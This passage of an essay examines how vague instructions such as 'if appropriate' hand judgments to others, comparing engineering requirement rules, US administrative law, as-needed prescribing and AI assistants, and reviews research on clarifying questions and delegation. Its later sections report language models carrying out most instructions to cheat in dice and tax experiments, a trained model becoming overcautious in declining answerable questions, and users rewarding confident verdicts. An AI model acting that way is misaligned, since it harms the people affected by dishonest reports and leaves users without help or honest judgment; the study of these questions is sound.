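Later writers have tried to settle whether taking the hill was practicable. Kleinsmith (2019), in *Gettysburg Day One*, notes that the Confederates had brought more men into action than the Union (26,364 against 20,617) and lost fewer (4,844 against 8,383). But Kleinsmith judges practicability by the condition of the troops, what the commanders knew about the enemy and how much daylight remained, and concludes that an attack had little or no chance. Bednarski scores Ewell against principles drawn from Sun Tzu, the nineteenth-century strategist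 Antoine Jomini and a modern US Army field manual, and finds that he followed 88% of them. Lee wrote in his report that his troops were exhausted and that he did not know how near the rest of the Union army was, but he didn't say how much exhaustion or uncertainty would have made the attack impracticable. Each writer therefore had to choose a standard for practicability, as Ewell did that afternoon.

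## How do engineering, law and medicine handle the same wording?

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) lists Lee's "if practicable" among the phrases that engineers should keep out of technical requirements. American courts are more tolerant, and read "appropriate" in a statute as one way for Congress to give a decision to a government agency. Hospitals depend on such wording, because doctors prescribe many drugs "as needed" and leave the nurse to judge when the patient needs one.

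### Engineering tries to remove it

In the 1990s, engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center built the Automated Requirements Measurement tool (ARM) to search for weak wording in requirements specifications, the documents that set out what a system must do. Wilson describes the tool in *Writing Effective Requirements Specifications* (1997). ARM reads a specification line by line and counts a line as a requirement if it contains an imperative such as "shall" or "must". It then searches for phrases on a list and prints each line that contains a "weak phrase" so that a person can review it. In one of Wilson's examples, a system "shall have the capability to generate reports" that cover three maintenance schedules "at a minimum". ARM counts "capability to" and "at a minimum" as weak phrases, but it doesn't assess whether the requirement is correct. Wilson's group ran ARM on more than fifty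 NASA specifications and then read the poorer ones in detail.

"As appropriate" is another weak phrase. According to Wilson, it means that the specification either defines the requirement elsewhere or, worse, leaves it open to subjective interpretation. Similarly, "refund if appropriate" is open to interpretation unless the shop has a refund policy. ARM can't distinguish these cases because it only matches words.

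NASA had a commercial reason to care about such wording, because a specification serves as a contract that buyer and supplier both use to design tests and settle disputes. Wilson warns against phrases that let the supplier choose how far to satisfy a requirement, such as "if required", "as appropriate" and "if practical". If a contract requires "adequate" lighting in a control room, the supplier can install the cheapest lamps it can defend, and no test will show that it has failed. Wilson's model requirement is that the spacecraft must align its main axis on the line between the Earth and the Sun when three or more star trackers lose their reference stars, a condition that anyone with the readings can check.

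INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) gives similar advice in numbered rules. Rule R8 is to avoid "escape clauses", vague conditions such as "if necessary", "where possible", "as appropriate" and "if practicable". "If appropriate" is not among the examples, but rule R7 covers the adjective "appropriate", together with "reasonable", "sufficient" and "adequate". Rule R27 requires writers to state when a condition applies, so that engineers don't have to rely on the inferences from context that Grice described, even though these are useful in conversation.

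NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, the current checklist in its systems engineering handbook, treats "as appropriate" as ambiguous and "appropriate", "adequate" and "if required" as unverifiable. It lets writers leave a decision open as long as they flag it. Instead of leaving a value "To Be Determined", the writer should give a best estimate, mark it "To Be Resolved", and record the rationale, the remaining work, the person responsible and a deadline.

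Engineers also leave many decisions to the supplier on purpose. Under the NASA checklist, requirements should state what the buyer needs, not how to provide it. The supplier can then choose the method, but the buyer still decides what counts as success.

Even people who write these rules find the words hard to remove. Wilson splits a tangled requirement about financial comparisons into short numbered lines. The improved version still calls for "timely" information in "sufficient detail" to reveal "important" differences, although Wilson's guidelines advise against "timely". INCOSE's guide uses "appropriate" in several of its rules, which is easier to defend because those rules are for engineers whom INCOSE trusts to use their judgment.

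### A word list applied to a prompt

Suppose a letting agent gives an assistant the five instructions below. A simple program checks them against the examples in INCOSE's rules R7 and R8 and against the ambiguous and unverifiable terms on NASA's checklist.

| Instruction | What the lists flag | What the assistant has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Organize this week's repair requests by date." | "organize" | Nothing |
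| "Send a plumber if necessary, at a reasonable price." | "if necessary", "reasonable" | Which leaks can wait; how much is too much |
| "Tell the landlord about the serious ones." | "about" | Which repairs are serious |
| "Tidy the shared folder." | Nothing | Which files should go |
| "Give flat 4 a discount for the week without heating." | Nothing | How large the discount should be |

The program flags four expressions but finds only two of the five value judgments the assistant has to make. NASA's checklist covers "organize" because it includes all words ending in "-ize", presumably to catch "maximize" and "minimize". INCOSE lists "about" because it can mean "approximately", which it doesn't here.

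Both lists are only examples, so the agent could easily close some of the gaps by adding words such as "serious". It could also add "tidy", but then "clean", "sort out" and "improve" would belong on the list too, and the program would soon flag most requests. No word list could catch the discount, because the problem is a missing amount. A human reviewer could still notice the omission, since another INCOSE rule, R33, requires a range of values for every quantity.

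A word list is therefore an easy way to find some implicit delegations, but the absence of listed words is weak evidence that a prompt has no implicit delegations.

### US law reads it as a grant of power

For forty years, American courts followed a rule from a 1984 case, Chevron. If a statute was clear, the court applied it. If it did not address the point in dispute or was ambiguous about it, the court had to accept the responsible agency's reading as long as that reading was reasonable, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court came to justify this by presuming that when Congress left an ambiguity in a law for an agency to administer, it wanted the agency to resolve it, so courts in effect treated unclear wording as an implicit delegation.

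In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, by six votes to three (FindLaw, 2024). The dispute was over who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats. Federal law allows fishery plans to require observers on board and names three groups of vessels that must cover the cost. Atlantic herring boats are not in any of these groups, but the National Marine Fisheries Service approved a rule under which their owners could have to pay for observers, which the agency estimated would cost up to $710 a day. Two appeals courts had upheld the rule.

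The Court held that ambiguity in a statute is not a delegation. Congress may have been unable to answer the question or may never have considered it, and many ambiguities are probably unintentional. Similarly, a person who types "if appropriate" from habit may not mean to delegate anything. When a statute is unclear, judges must now find its best reading for themselves.

But the Court accepted that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that the agency should decide. It said Congress can arrange this by expressly giving the agency the power to define a term, by empowering it to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by limiting it with a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then set the boundaries of the agency's authority and ensure that the agency has engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them.

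Goodson, in *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* (2024), explains why "appropriate" still gives agencies discretion after Chevron was overruled. The phrase at issue in Chevron, "stationary source", was ambiguous because it could mean a single piece of polluting equipment or a whole plant. Goodson calls "appropriate" "unambiguously open-ended", and therefore an explicit grant of authority to choose among many options, but concedes that some terms fall between the two categories. Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ambiguity and vagueness.

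On Goodson's view, "refund if appropriate" looks like an explicit delegation, but that depends on who wrote it. Statute drafters can be expected to know how courts read "appropriate", so using it comes close to announcing a delegation. A shop owner has no such convention to rely on and may not realise that the word leaves a decision open.

### The dispute over implied grants

Scholars disagree about how much discretion an agency has when Congress has not spelled it out. In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) argue that courts should start with the clause that gives the agency its power to act, rather than with the unclear word. They distinguish clauses that authorise rules on a specific matter from general "housekeeping" clauses, which let an agency make rules to carry out a statute, and they recognise hybrids of the two. Courts would review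 rules made under specific or hybrid clauses only for reasoned decisionmaking, but would use their own judgment on rules made under general clauses. The word "appropriate" could then give an agency more or less freedom depending on the clause that contains it.

Stephenson (2026), in *The Gray Area*, argues that Loper Bright ended the blanket presumption of implied delegation but left courts free to find an implied delegation in particular cases. In a summary on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Stephenson draws a test from two 1940s cases: whether an agency must set the boundary of an imprecise category, such as "employer", "producer" or "small", to do its job. In one case, an agency had to decide whether a railway was a "producer" of coal if it burned coal from mines it had arrangements with, and the Supreme Court accepted the agency's answer. Deciding whether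 a late courier makes a refund "appropriate" is a similar task, since some complaints clearly qualify and others clearly don't.

Sohoni's *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) likewise accepts that a statute may delegate even if its terms are not crystal clear. Mulvey and Pepson's *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) reviews the Supreme Court's first full term after Loper Bright and instead stresses how the Court used that decision to insist on independent review by judges, which leaves less room for implied grants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* suggests that Congress state what it is delegating and where the limits are, so that courts need only enforce those limits.

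The herring case has since become a dispute over the word "appropriate". The fisheries law also allows plans to include other measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery. A district court has upheld the observer rule since Loper Bright, and the fishermen's lawyers have appealed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the fishermen, reports that one of the objections is misuse of the "necessary and appropriate" power. People can therefore agree that the word gives an agency some discretion and still disagree about whether that includes making someone else pay.

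### How a court reviews what is "appropriate"

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed such a judgment. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may regulate hazardous emissions from power plants only if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary" after studying the dangers to public health. The EPA found regulation appropriate because the emissions posed risks to health and the environment and technology was available to reduce them. It decided cost was irrelevant at that stage.

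The EPA estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could quantify from cutting the hazardous pollutants themselves came to only $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also cut other pollution, a benefit worth tens of billions more.

The Court held, five to four, that the EPA had acted unreasonably. Justice Scalia's majority opinion accepted that "appropriate" gives an agency flexibility, but held that an agency can't use that flexibility to ignore something as important as cost. The Court did not decide how much cost would be too much, or require a formal comparison of costs and benefits. It also refused to uphold the rule on the basis of the larger benefits, because the EPA had not relied on them when it made the finding. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the emission limits, and that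 this was enough.

The Court was therefore reviewing the EPA's reasons, not replacing its standard. An agency has to show which considerations it weighed, and judges assess its decision by the explanation it gave at the time. A shop owner could review an assistant's refunds in much the same way. If the assistant refunded ten customers without considering the cost to the shop, the owner could object to that omission without first settling a refund policy.

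However, an agency's standard can change even when it gives reasons. In 2016 the EPA considered cost and found that regulating the plants was still appropriate. It withdrew that finding in 2020, under a different president, and restored it in 2023. It published detailed reasons each time, while the word "appropriate" remained in the statute.

### Medicine depends on it

Doctors write "PRN" (short for the Latin *pro re nata*) on a prescription when they want the patient to have a drug only as needed. The nurse assesses the patient before each dose and decides whether the patient meets the prescription's condition for giving it. Pain, constipation and sleeplessness come and go, and the doctor is rarely at the bedside when they do. A fixed schedule would give some patients drugs they don't need and make others wait.

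French official guidance tries to limit how much a PRN prescription leaves open. The prescription should specify the drug, the dose, how to give it and how long the prescription remains valid, and clearly state what triggers a dose. Ripoche, Rodier and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how well prescriptions at a geriatric hospital in Paris followed this guidance. On one day in each unit in spring 2025, they collected every active prescription for patients aged 65 or over. The 316 patients had 1,035 PRN prescriptions, about a quarter of their total.

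Seven professionals then rated the wording of the PRN prescriptions without seeing one another's answers. They were a doctor and a nurse from each of three types of unit, and one pharmacist. A prescription passed if the rater thought it contained enough information for someone to decide safely when to give the drug. The researchers provided no checklist, because they wanted the raters' everyday judgment.

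| Rater | Prescriptions rated clear enough |
|---|---|
| Nurse, acute care | 80.4% |
| Nurse, rehabilitation | 80.0% |
| Nurse, long-term care | 87.5% |
| Doctor, acute care | 90.0% |
| Doctor, rehabilitation | 89.7% |
| Doctor, long-term care | 71.5% |
| Pharmacist | 65.1% |
| All seven | 51.3% |

The last figure needs careful reading because unanimity gets harder with every extra rater. The pharmacist objected to 361 of the 504 prescriptions that not all seven raters accepted. If the seven had judged independently at the rates in the table, they would have unanimously accepted only about 21% of the prescriptions, so they agreed more than chance would predict. They still didn't agree much, as pairs of raters scored between 0.17 and 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

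Ripoche and colleagues attribute the differences to training, experience and responsibilities. That is plausible, but the acute-care doctor was more lenient than the acute-care nurse, while in long-term care the doctor was much stricter than the nurse. With only one person in each post, a difference between professions may just be a difference between two people.

The study also measured whether raters found a wording clear, not what they would have done, and Ripoche and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the doses patients received. Two nurses could both accept "if agitated" and then give the drug to different patients. A nurse who rejects the wording might still have no trouble applying it to a patient she has looked after for months.

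After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the odds of clear wording were more than four times as high for stomach and bowel drugs as for other drugs, and about one-twentieth as high for sedatives and sleeping pills. All raters agreed on insulin prescriptions that followed a hospital protocol, though insulin accounted for only 27 of the 1,035 prescriptions. Ripoche and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether objective criteria exist. A nurse can measure blood sugar and count bowel movements, but has to judge whether a confused patient is agitated enough to need a sedative.

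An insulin protocol still contains a value judgment. Somebody decided at an earlier meeting what blood sugar level justifies an injection and its risks, and the nurse applies that standard at the bedside. The people at the meeting had more time to think than the nurse does, but they could not see the patient.

There is less evidence that vague wording harms patients. Drawing on earlier studies and reviews, Ripoche and colleagues warn that nurses and doctors may interpret a prescription differently, which may contribute to overtreatment, undertreatment and adverse events. They cite, among other work, a 2018 systematic review of patient safety in as-needed (PRN) prescribing by Vaismoradi, Amaniyan and Jordan. Their study did not test for harm, and they call for research on whether differences in interpretation lead to medication errors.

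A rule about wording can easily fail. The French guidance calls for a period of validity, but none of the 1,035 prescriptions had a documented stop date. In long-term care, they lasted 263 days on average.

### Where the comparisons with AI assistants fail

The three fields would treat the letting agent's "Send a plumber if necessary" differently. An engineer would replace it with something like "Send a plumber within two hours if water is coming through a ceiling". A court would let the assistant decide, but expect reasons that took account of the tenant, the landlord's bill and the state of the building. A hospital would keep the phrase, list the signs that justify a call-out, and choose the firm in advance.

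The engineering approach assumes that precise wording is worth the effort. A specification may govern years of work by a supplier who gains from doing less, and a team can spend months on it. The letting agent wants to spend ten seconds on the instruction, and may not have read the repair requests. Wilson's guidelines also require a specification to cover every situation the system will encounter, while people often ask an assistant to look through a pile of cases because they don't know what is in it. A ban on vague phrases makes more sense for a company's standing instructions to a chatbot, because the company writes them once and the chatbot applies them to thousands of customers.

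Legal review relies on institutions that a conversation with an assistant lacks. Agencies publish their reasons, opponents with money at stake search them for mistakes, and an independent court decides. With the forty complaints, the shop owner has the roles of both Congress and the court, and may not read the explanations at all. The customers who lose out never see them. A model can also write a plausible reason for almost any refund, whether or not that reason produced the decision. Agencies can do the same, but their opponents have a financial incentive to catch it.

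Agencies also have to keep dealing with Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that a 1983 ruling made one requirement to consult congressional committees unenforceable, yet the Pentagon's requests to those committees to move money rose from roughly 40 a year to nearly 70. The Pentagon complied because the same committees pass legislation affecting it every year. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no comparable relationship with the user.

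When a court decides that a statute has not delegated a question, it answers the question itself. An assistant that reaches the same conclusion about a request can only ask the user, who may not have an answer.

Medicine is a closer comparison, because a PRN prescription is an everyday instruction to someone who must act on it soon. But a nurse is trained in what the condition means, can examine the patient, and can phone the doctor. The agreement on insulin also involved a condition that people could measure. No instrument measures whether a customer deserves a refund, so a written rule for refunds may be closer to a sedative prescription than to an insulin protocol.

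When one hospital nurse takes over from another, they may discover that they read a prescription differently. If a business sends every complaint to one model, the model's decisions may look consistent because nobody else has interpreted the instruction.

The doctor's control over the dose is easier to copy in a request to an AI assistant. Even when "as needed" leaves the timing to the nurse, the prescription fixes the drug and the amount, which limits the harm from any single misjudgment. "Offer a refund if appropriate" leaves the assistant to decide both when to pay and how much.

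## Why does the transfer go unnoticed?

Suppose a head teacher gives an assistant sixty replies to a parent survey and types "Summarise these and include the main concerns." Thirty-one parents complain about parking, fourteen about lunches and nine about homework. Two write that older pupils are bullying their children on the school bus. The assistant returns a clear page about parking, lunches and homework. It has taken "main" to mean "most common", although the head teacher would have put the bus first.

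The head teacher could have noticed the gap while typing the request or reading the summary, and the assistant could have pointed it out. Research on users mostly concerns conversations between people, while the research on models is newer, but many of the models tested are already old.

### What users assume the assistant knows

People can leave things out of a request because they rely on common ground, the information that people in a conversation take themselves to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately that she will be in town tomorrow, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email to both, her visit is common ground between them. On one definition, something is common ground between two people when both believe it, both believe that they both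 believe it, and both believe that too.

The head teacher believes that bullying is more serious than parking, and the model would very likely agree if she asked. But the model has no particular reason to think that she means "most serious" by "main", so their agreement about bullying doesn't settle how to read the request. A deputy who was with her at last month's meeting about the bus would have a reason to read it that way. She may be writing to the model as she would to the deputy.

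In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) tested how well speakers judge what listeners have understood. In each of forty pairs, one person read ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey a particular meaning, and the other tried to identify it. Twelve sentences had ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. Four contained an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

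Listeners in the study misunderstood speakers 39% of the time. Schonwlad writes in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a university news report on the study, that speakers were wrong in 46% of the cases where they thought they had got their meaning across. That doesn't fit the report's other figures, but the figures fit together if speakers were confident about 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood and doubtful about 12% of those that listeners understood. On that reading, speakers expected listeners to understand about 72 of every 100 sentences, and listeners understood 61.

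People who overheard the exchange and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to recognise that they may be hard to understand. If typing has the same effect, a colleague reading over the head teacher's shoulder would be more likely than she is to ask what "main" means.

The experiment applies best to users who already have a standard in mind, not to a head teacher who has never weighed frequency against seriousness. The speakers also relied on intonation, which a typed request lacks. They overestimated less when a single word was ambiguous, apparently because they realised that intonation couldn't help. People who type might therefore be more careful.

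A study of hospital interns is closer to implicit delegation because it concerned what people considered most important. According to the University of Chicago's *All research* page, interns going off duty handed their patients over to interns coming on. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not recognise the information that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handoffs were of high quality. They had similar training and worked in the same hospital, so they had more common ground than most users have with an assistant.

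Familiar language may make the problem worse. The University of Chicago page also summarises *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), in which Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern, and both groups were more confident about the language closer to their own. An assistant that writes like a well-informed colleague might encourage similar overconfidence in its users, but the study did not involve machines.

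### How a finished answer hides the choice

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues) compares several possible replies to the question "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" A chatbot can answer "Yes, it is!", discuss dress codes, fabrics and colours at length, or ask what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. The long reply and the question both show that the answer depends on details the user hasn't given, but "Yes, it is!" doesn't show that the chatbot must have assumed a dress code.

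The transfer is even harder to notice in the survey summary, because the summary doesn't look like a judgment. The head teacher can check the spelling and ask whether thirty-one complaints about parking sounds right. But to discover that the summary leaves out the bus, she would have to read the sixty replies, which is the work she was trying to avoid. The quality of the writing wouldn't alert her either, since a summary organised by seriousness would read just as well.

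A new secretary given the same job might come back after ten minutes to ask whether two complaints are enough to count. Even a secretary who didn't ask might mention the bus at lunch. An assistant usually delivers one finished document in an even tone, so the reader can't tell which parts were easy and which required a choice. This explanation is based mostly on what such documents look like, because few researchers have directly tested whether users notice the unmentioned choices. Keysar and Henly's study offers some indirect support. Its listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so speakers couldn't use that confidence to judge whether they had been understood.

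### Do people prefer not to notice?

People sometimes benefit from being vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver stopped for speeding who asks the officer whether they can settle the matter right now. Both understand that this is a bribe, but neither has to acknowledge it. A vague request to an assistant might likewise let users get something they would be embarrassed to ask for directly.

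Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

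| How participants made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

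The fall in honesty from 75% to 15% probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. A random choice among the three example sets would have been honest a third of the time. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported die rolls, so that a participant one notch short of full accuracy was not counted the same as one who always wanted sixes. Their main findings held in that analysis and when they relabelled the dial, so vague goals did increase cheating.

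Vague instructions can't explain the whole decline in honesty. Honesty had already fallen from 95% to 75% among participants who wrote an explicit rule for every roll and so had to spell out any cheating. The researchers had not expected this drop. Delegating to a machine seems to have made cheating easier even when the instructions were clear.

People usually give instructions to AI assistants in words, so the third study is more relevant here. In it, 390 participants wrote instructions for people and for language models. *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes one participant who wrote that the machine should do what it thought right, but "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Participants classified about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules. Outside raters classified 40%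 that way. Both figures are far below the rate with the dial, so being able to write vaguely was not enough to make most people hint at cheating.

These experiments don't show that people making ordinary requests avoid knowing what they have delegated. Every participant knew the honest answer and could earn money by giving a different one. The head teacher has no such answer to avoid, and probably gains nothing from a summary that leaves out the bus. The experiments also don't establish why vague goals led to more cheating. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, but they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions.

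The results are more relevant when a user gains from a choice they would not want to spell out. A salesperson who asks for "a few convincing reviews" may not want to know whether the reviews are true. Köbis and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission case against the seller of a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into specific, false claims.

A human assistant is also more likely to make such a user face what they have asked for, because a human is more likely to refuse, and a refusal shows the user how someone else understood the instruction. Across the dice task and a similar one about tax, people carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now old, carried out about 60% to 95%.

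### Models that recognise a gap and answer anyway

A model might fail to mention an open judgment because it can't detect it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this explanation on 1,000 factual questions. Human annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and the rest clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

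They tested ten models on the questions in two ways. In one, the model had to answer the question, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. In the other, the model only had to say whether the question was ambiguous. They then repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given passages |
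|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when they had to judge them, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% when they had to answer. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

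The models recognize ambiguity less reliably than it first appears. Qwen2.5-14B called ambiguous and clear questions ambiguous at almost the same rate, so its judgments were barely informative. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 distinguished the two better. Clarifying questions were rare and poorly targeted. Claude Haiku asked them for about 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than for the ambiguous ones. A model that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would have interrupted users constantly, often for no reason.

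The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But they generally made the models even less likely to ask for clarification, and GPT-4o's rate of recognising ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat supporting text as a sign that a question has an answer. If so, an assistant with a folder of survey replies might be less likely to ask what "main concerns" means than one with no documents, even though none of the replies defines "main".

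The study's instruction to answer directly may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. Most of the models are also old, and the paper gives inconsistent version numbers for the two Claude models. The questions were factual, and Su and Cardie's six named kinds of ambiguity don't include a missing standard. The models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often, as when a question about fighting in the First World War could refer to a continent or a single battle. A model that mainly looks for shared names could easily overlook a missing standard.

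*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from nine models that handle both images and text. The models were given tasks with unstated problems, such as an instruction that mentions a missing object, and often failed to raise problems that they could identify when asked explicitly. Requiring them to ask a clarifying question improved their performance substantially, which would be unlikely if they had been unable to detect the problems.

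### Did training on single replies cause this?

In 2024, two groups of researchers suggested that models rarely asked questions because of how companies trained them. Developers commonly show people, called raters, a conversation and several possible next replies, then train the model to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer. Raters usually judge each reply without seeing what follows, but the value of a question appears after the user has answered it.

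Suppose half of the raters judging replies to the head teacher's request want the most common concerns, and half want the most serious. A summary of the most common concerns pleases the first half. A reply that asks which kind is wanted pleases almost nobody, because it contains no summary. If raters could answer the question and see the resulting summary, nearly all of them would be pleased, but this would take one more exchange.

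Herlihy and colleagues put the same point formally. Let *θ* be what the user wants, *q* the request, *a* the reply and *U* how useful the result is to the user. Training on single replies looks for the reply that maximises the expected value of

*U*(*θ*, *q*, *a*),

while users would be better served by a model that maximises the expected value of

*U*(*θ*, *q*, the whole conversation).

The two goals coincide when the request is complete, but can differ when *q* reveals only part of *θ*. In a sample of 600 requests to chatbots, the researchers classified more than 23% as missing something important. GPT-4 still answered most such requests directly.

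*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes an attempt to correct the problem. The researchers simulated users who meant different things by the same question, had each one answer the model's clarifying question, and scored the clarifying question by whether the final answer matched what that user expected. When a direct answer scored as well as a clarifying question, they preferred the direct answer. Compared with standard training, this improved three small models by 4 to 5 points on F1, a measure of how well the answers matched what users expected.

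Both groups offered the explanation as a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues showed in an experiment that rewarding later results can teach a model to ask better questions, as the conjecture predicts. They did not show that rating single replies had made commercial models reluctant to ask. Su and Cardie also blame rewards for the gap they found, but they did not test that explanation.

Newer work supports the general idea that rewards determine how often models ask. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious. Adding a penalty reduced this caution, and the stronger of two penalties worked better. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) deals with a similar problem in scoring conversations. A fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would favour models that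 make assumptions, so the paper's penalty starts small and grows as the user reveals more.

Models sometimes ask too many clarifying questions. A model tested in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) did so when its prompt gave it the option to ask. After training that penalized questions, it answered directly more often and asked mainly about ambiguous requests. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) lists repeated clarification among the common failures that its prompts try to prevent. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying questions as scarce in practice, and models ask less often when acting through tools. The 2024 argument is probably right about one cause, but a model's prompt and later training can outweigh it.

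Showing raters the rest of the conversation might not be enough for value judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot, particularly on questions of value. In data about harmful content, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who has never considered what makes a parent's concern a "main" one may prefer the summary that reads best. The model then learns to produce such summaries, although nobody chose the standard they use for what counts as a main concern.

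### What people openly ask Claude to judge

Many people knowingly hand value judgments to an assistant, and Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often. They analysed consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that kept each one private. A small model first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several risks, including "value judgment distortion potential". A mild case might be a user occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values, and a severe one a user systematically relying on Claude for moral judgments.

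Anthropic reports that this risk appears at a mild level in roughly 1 in 70 conversations, at a moderate level in 1 in 210 and at a severe level in 1 in 2,100. These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, the two could still often disagree between mild and moderate. The rates also measure potential harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether a user has adopted values that are not their own.

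In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the judgment outright, with questions such as "am I wrong?" They most often wanted a verdict on somebody's character, and they rarely disagreed with Claude's answers. Anthropic concludes that users were "voluntarily ceding" their judgment. Users delegate openly in these cases, even if they don't examine the standard behind the verdict.

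We therefore can't infer from the study how common implicit delegations are. The head teacher's request would probably be rated "none", because it looks like office work and nobody in the conversation mentions values. Filtering out technical conversations makes sense for a study of people who depend on Claude for moral guidance, but it may also remove many requests in which a value judgment goes unnoticed.

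The study adds to doubts about training on immediate approval. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. People who volunteer ratings may not be typical. Still, when a user likes a confident verdict at the time, their rating gives the developer no reason to train the model to ask what the user values.

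### Telling three cases apart

The missing bus could have three different explanations, and the summary would look the same under each.

Perhaps nobody noticed that the request left a decision to the model. The head teacher thought "main concerns" was clear, and the model would have classified the request as clear too if asked. One could test this by giving the model only the request and asking whether it leaves anything open. GPT-4 would have failed this test for most of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions.

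The model may write the summary without mentioning that "main" could mean common or serious, even though it can identify both meanings when asked separately. Asking separately is a useful check only if it also includes clear requests, such as "list the replies in alphabetical order", because a model that labels those ambiguous too has not shown that it recognised the problem with "main".

Or perhaps the head teacher was content not to check what the assistant had left out. She may have heard about the bus and been happy to send the governors a summary that didn't mention it. One test would be to offer to show her which concerns the assistant omitted and why. She would probably accept if she had overlooked the choice, but might decline if she benefited from the omission. She might also decline because she is busy and trusts the summary, and an observer would find it hard to tell which reason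 applied.

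## How do models read such wording, and what do they decide?

Suppose a town library uses an assistant to answer appeals against late fines, and its standing instructions include "waive the fine if appropriate". The assistant could misread the instruction, for instance as a polite order to waive every fine. Or it could understand the instruction correctly and still waive fines that the librarian would have kept. Researchers have tested how models interpret such instructions and what they decide, but rarely both in the same study.

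### Reading implied requests

For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote thirty messages in which users imply what they want. Ten implied a request for guidance (for example, "I don't know how to start this assignment"), ten implied a request for information, and ten mainly expressed a feeling. The researchers gave 51 people and five models short definitions of these purposes and asked them to sort the messages.

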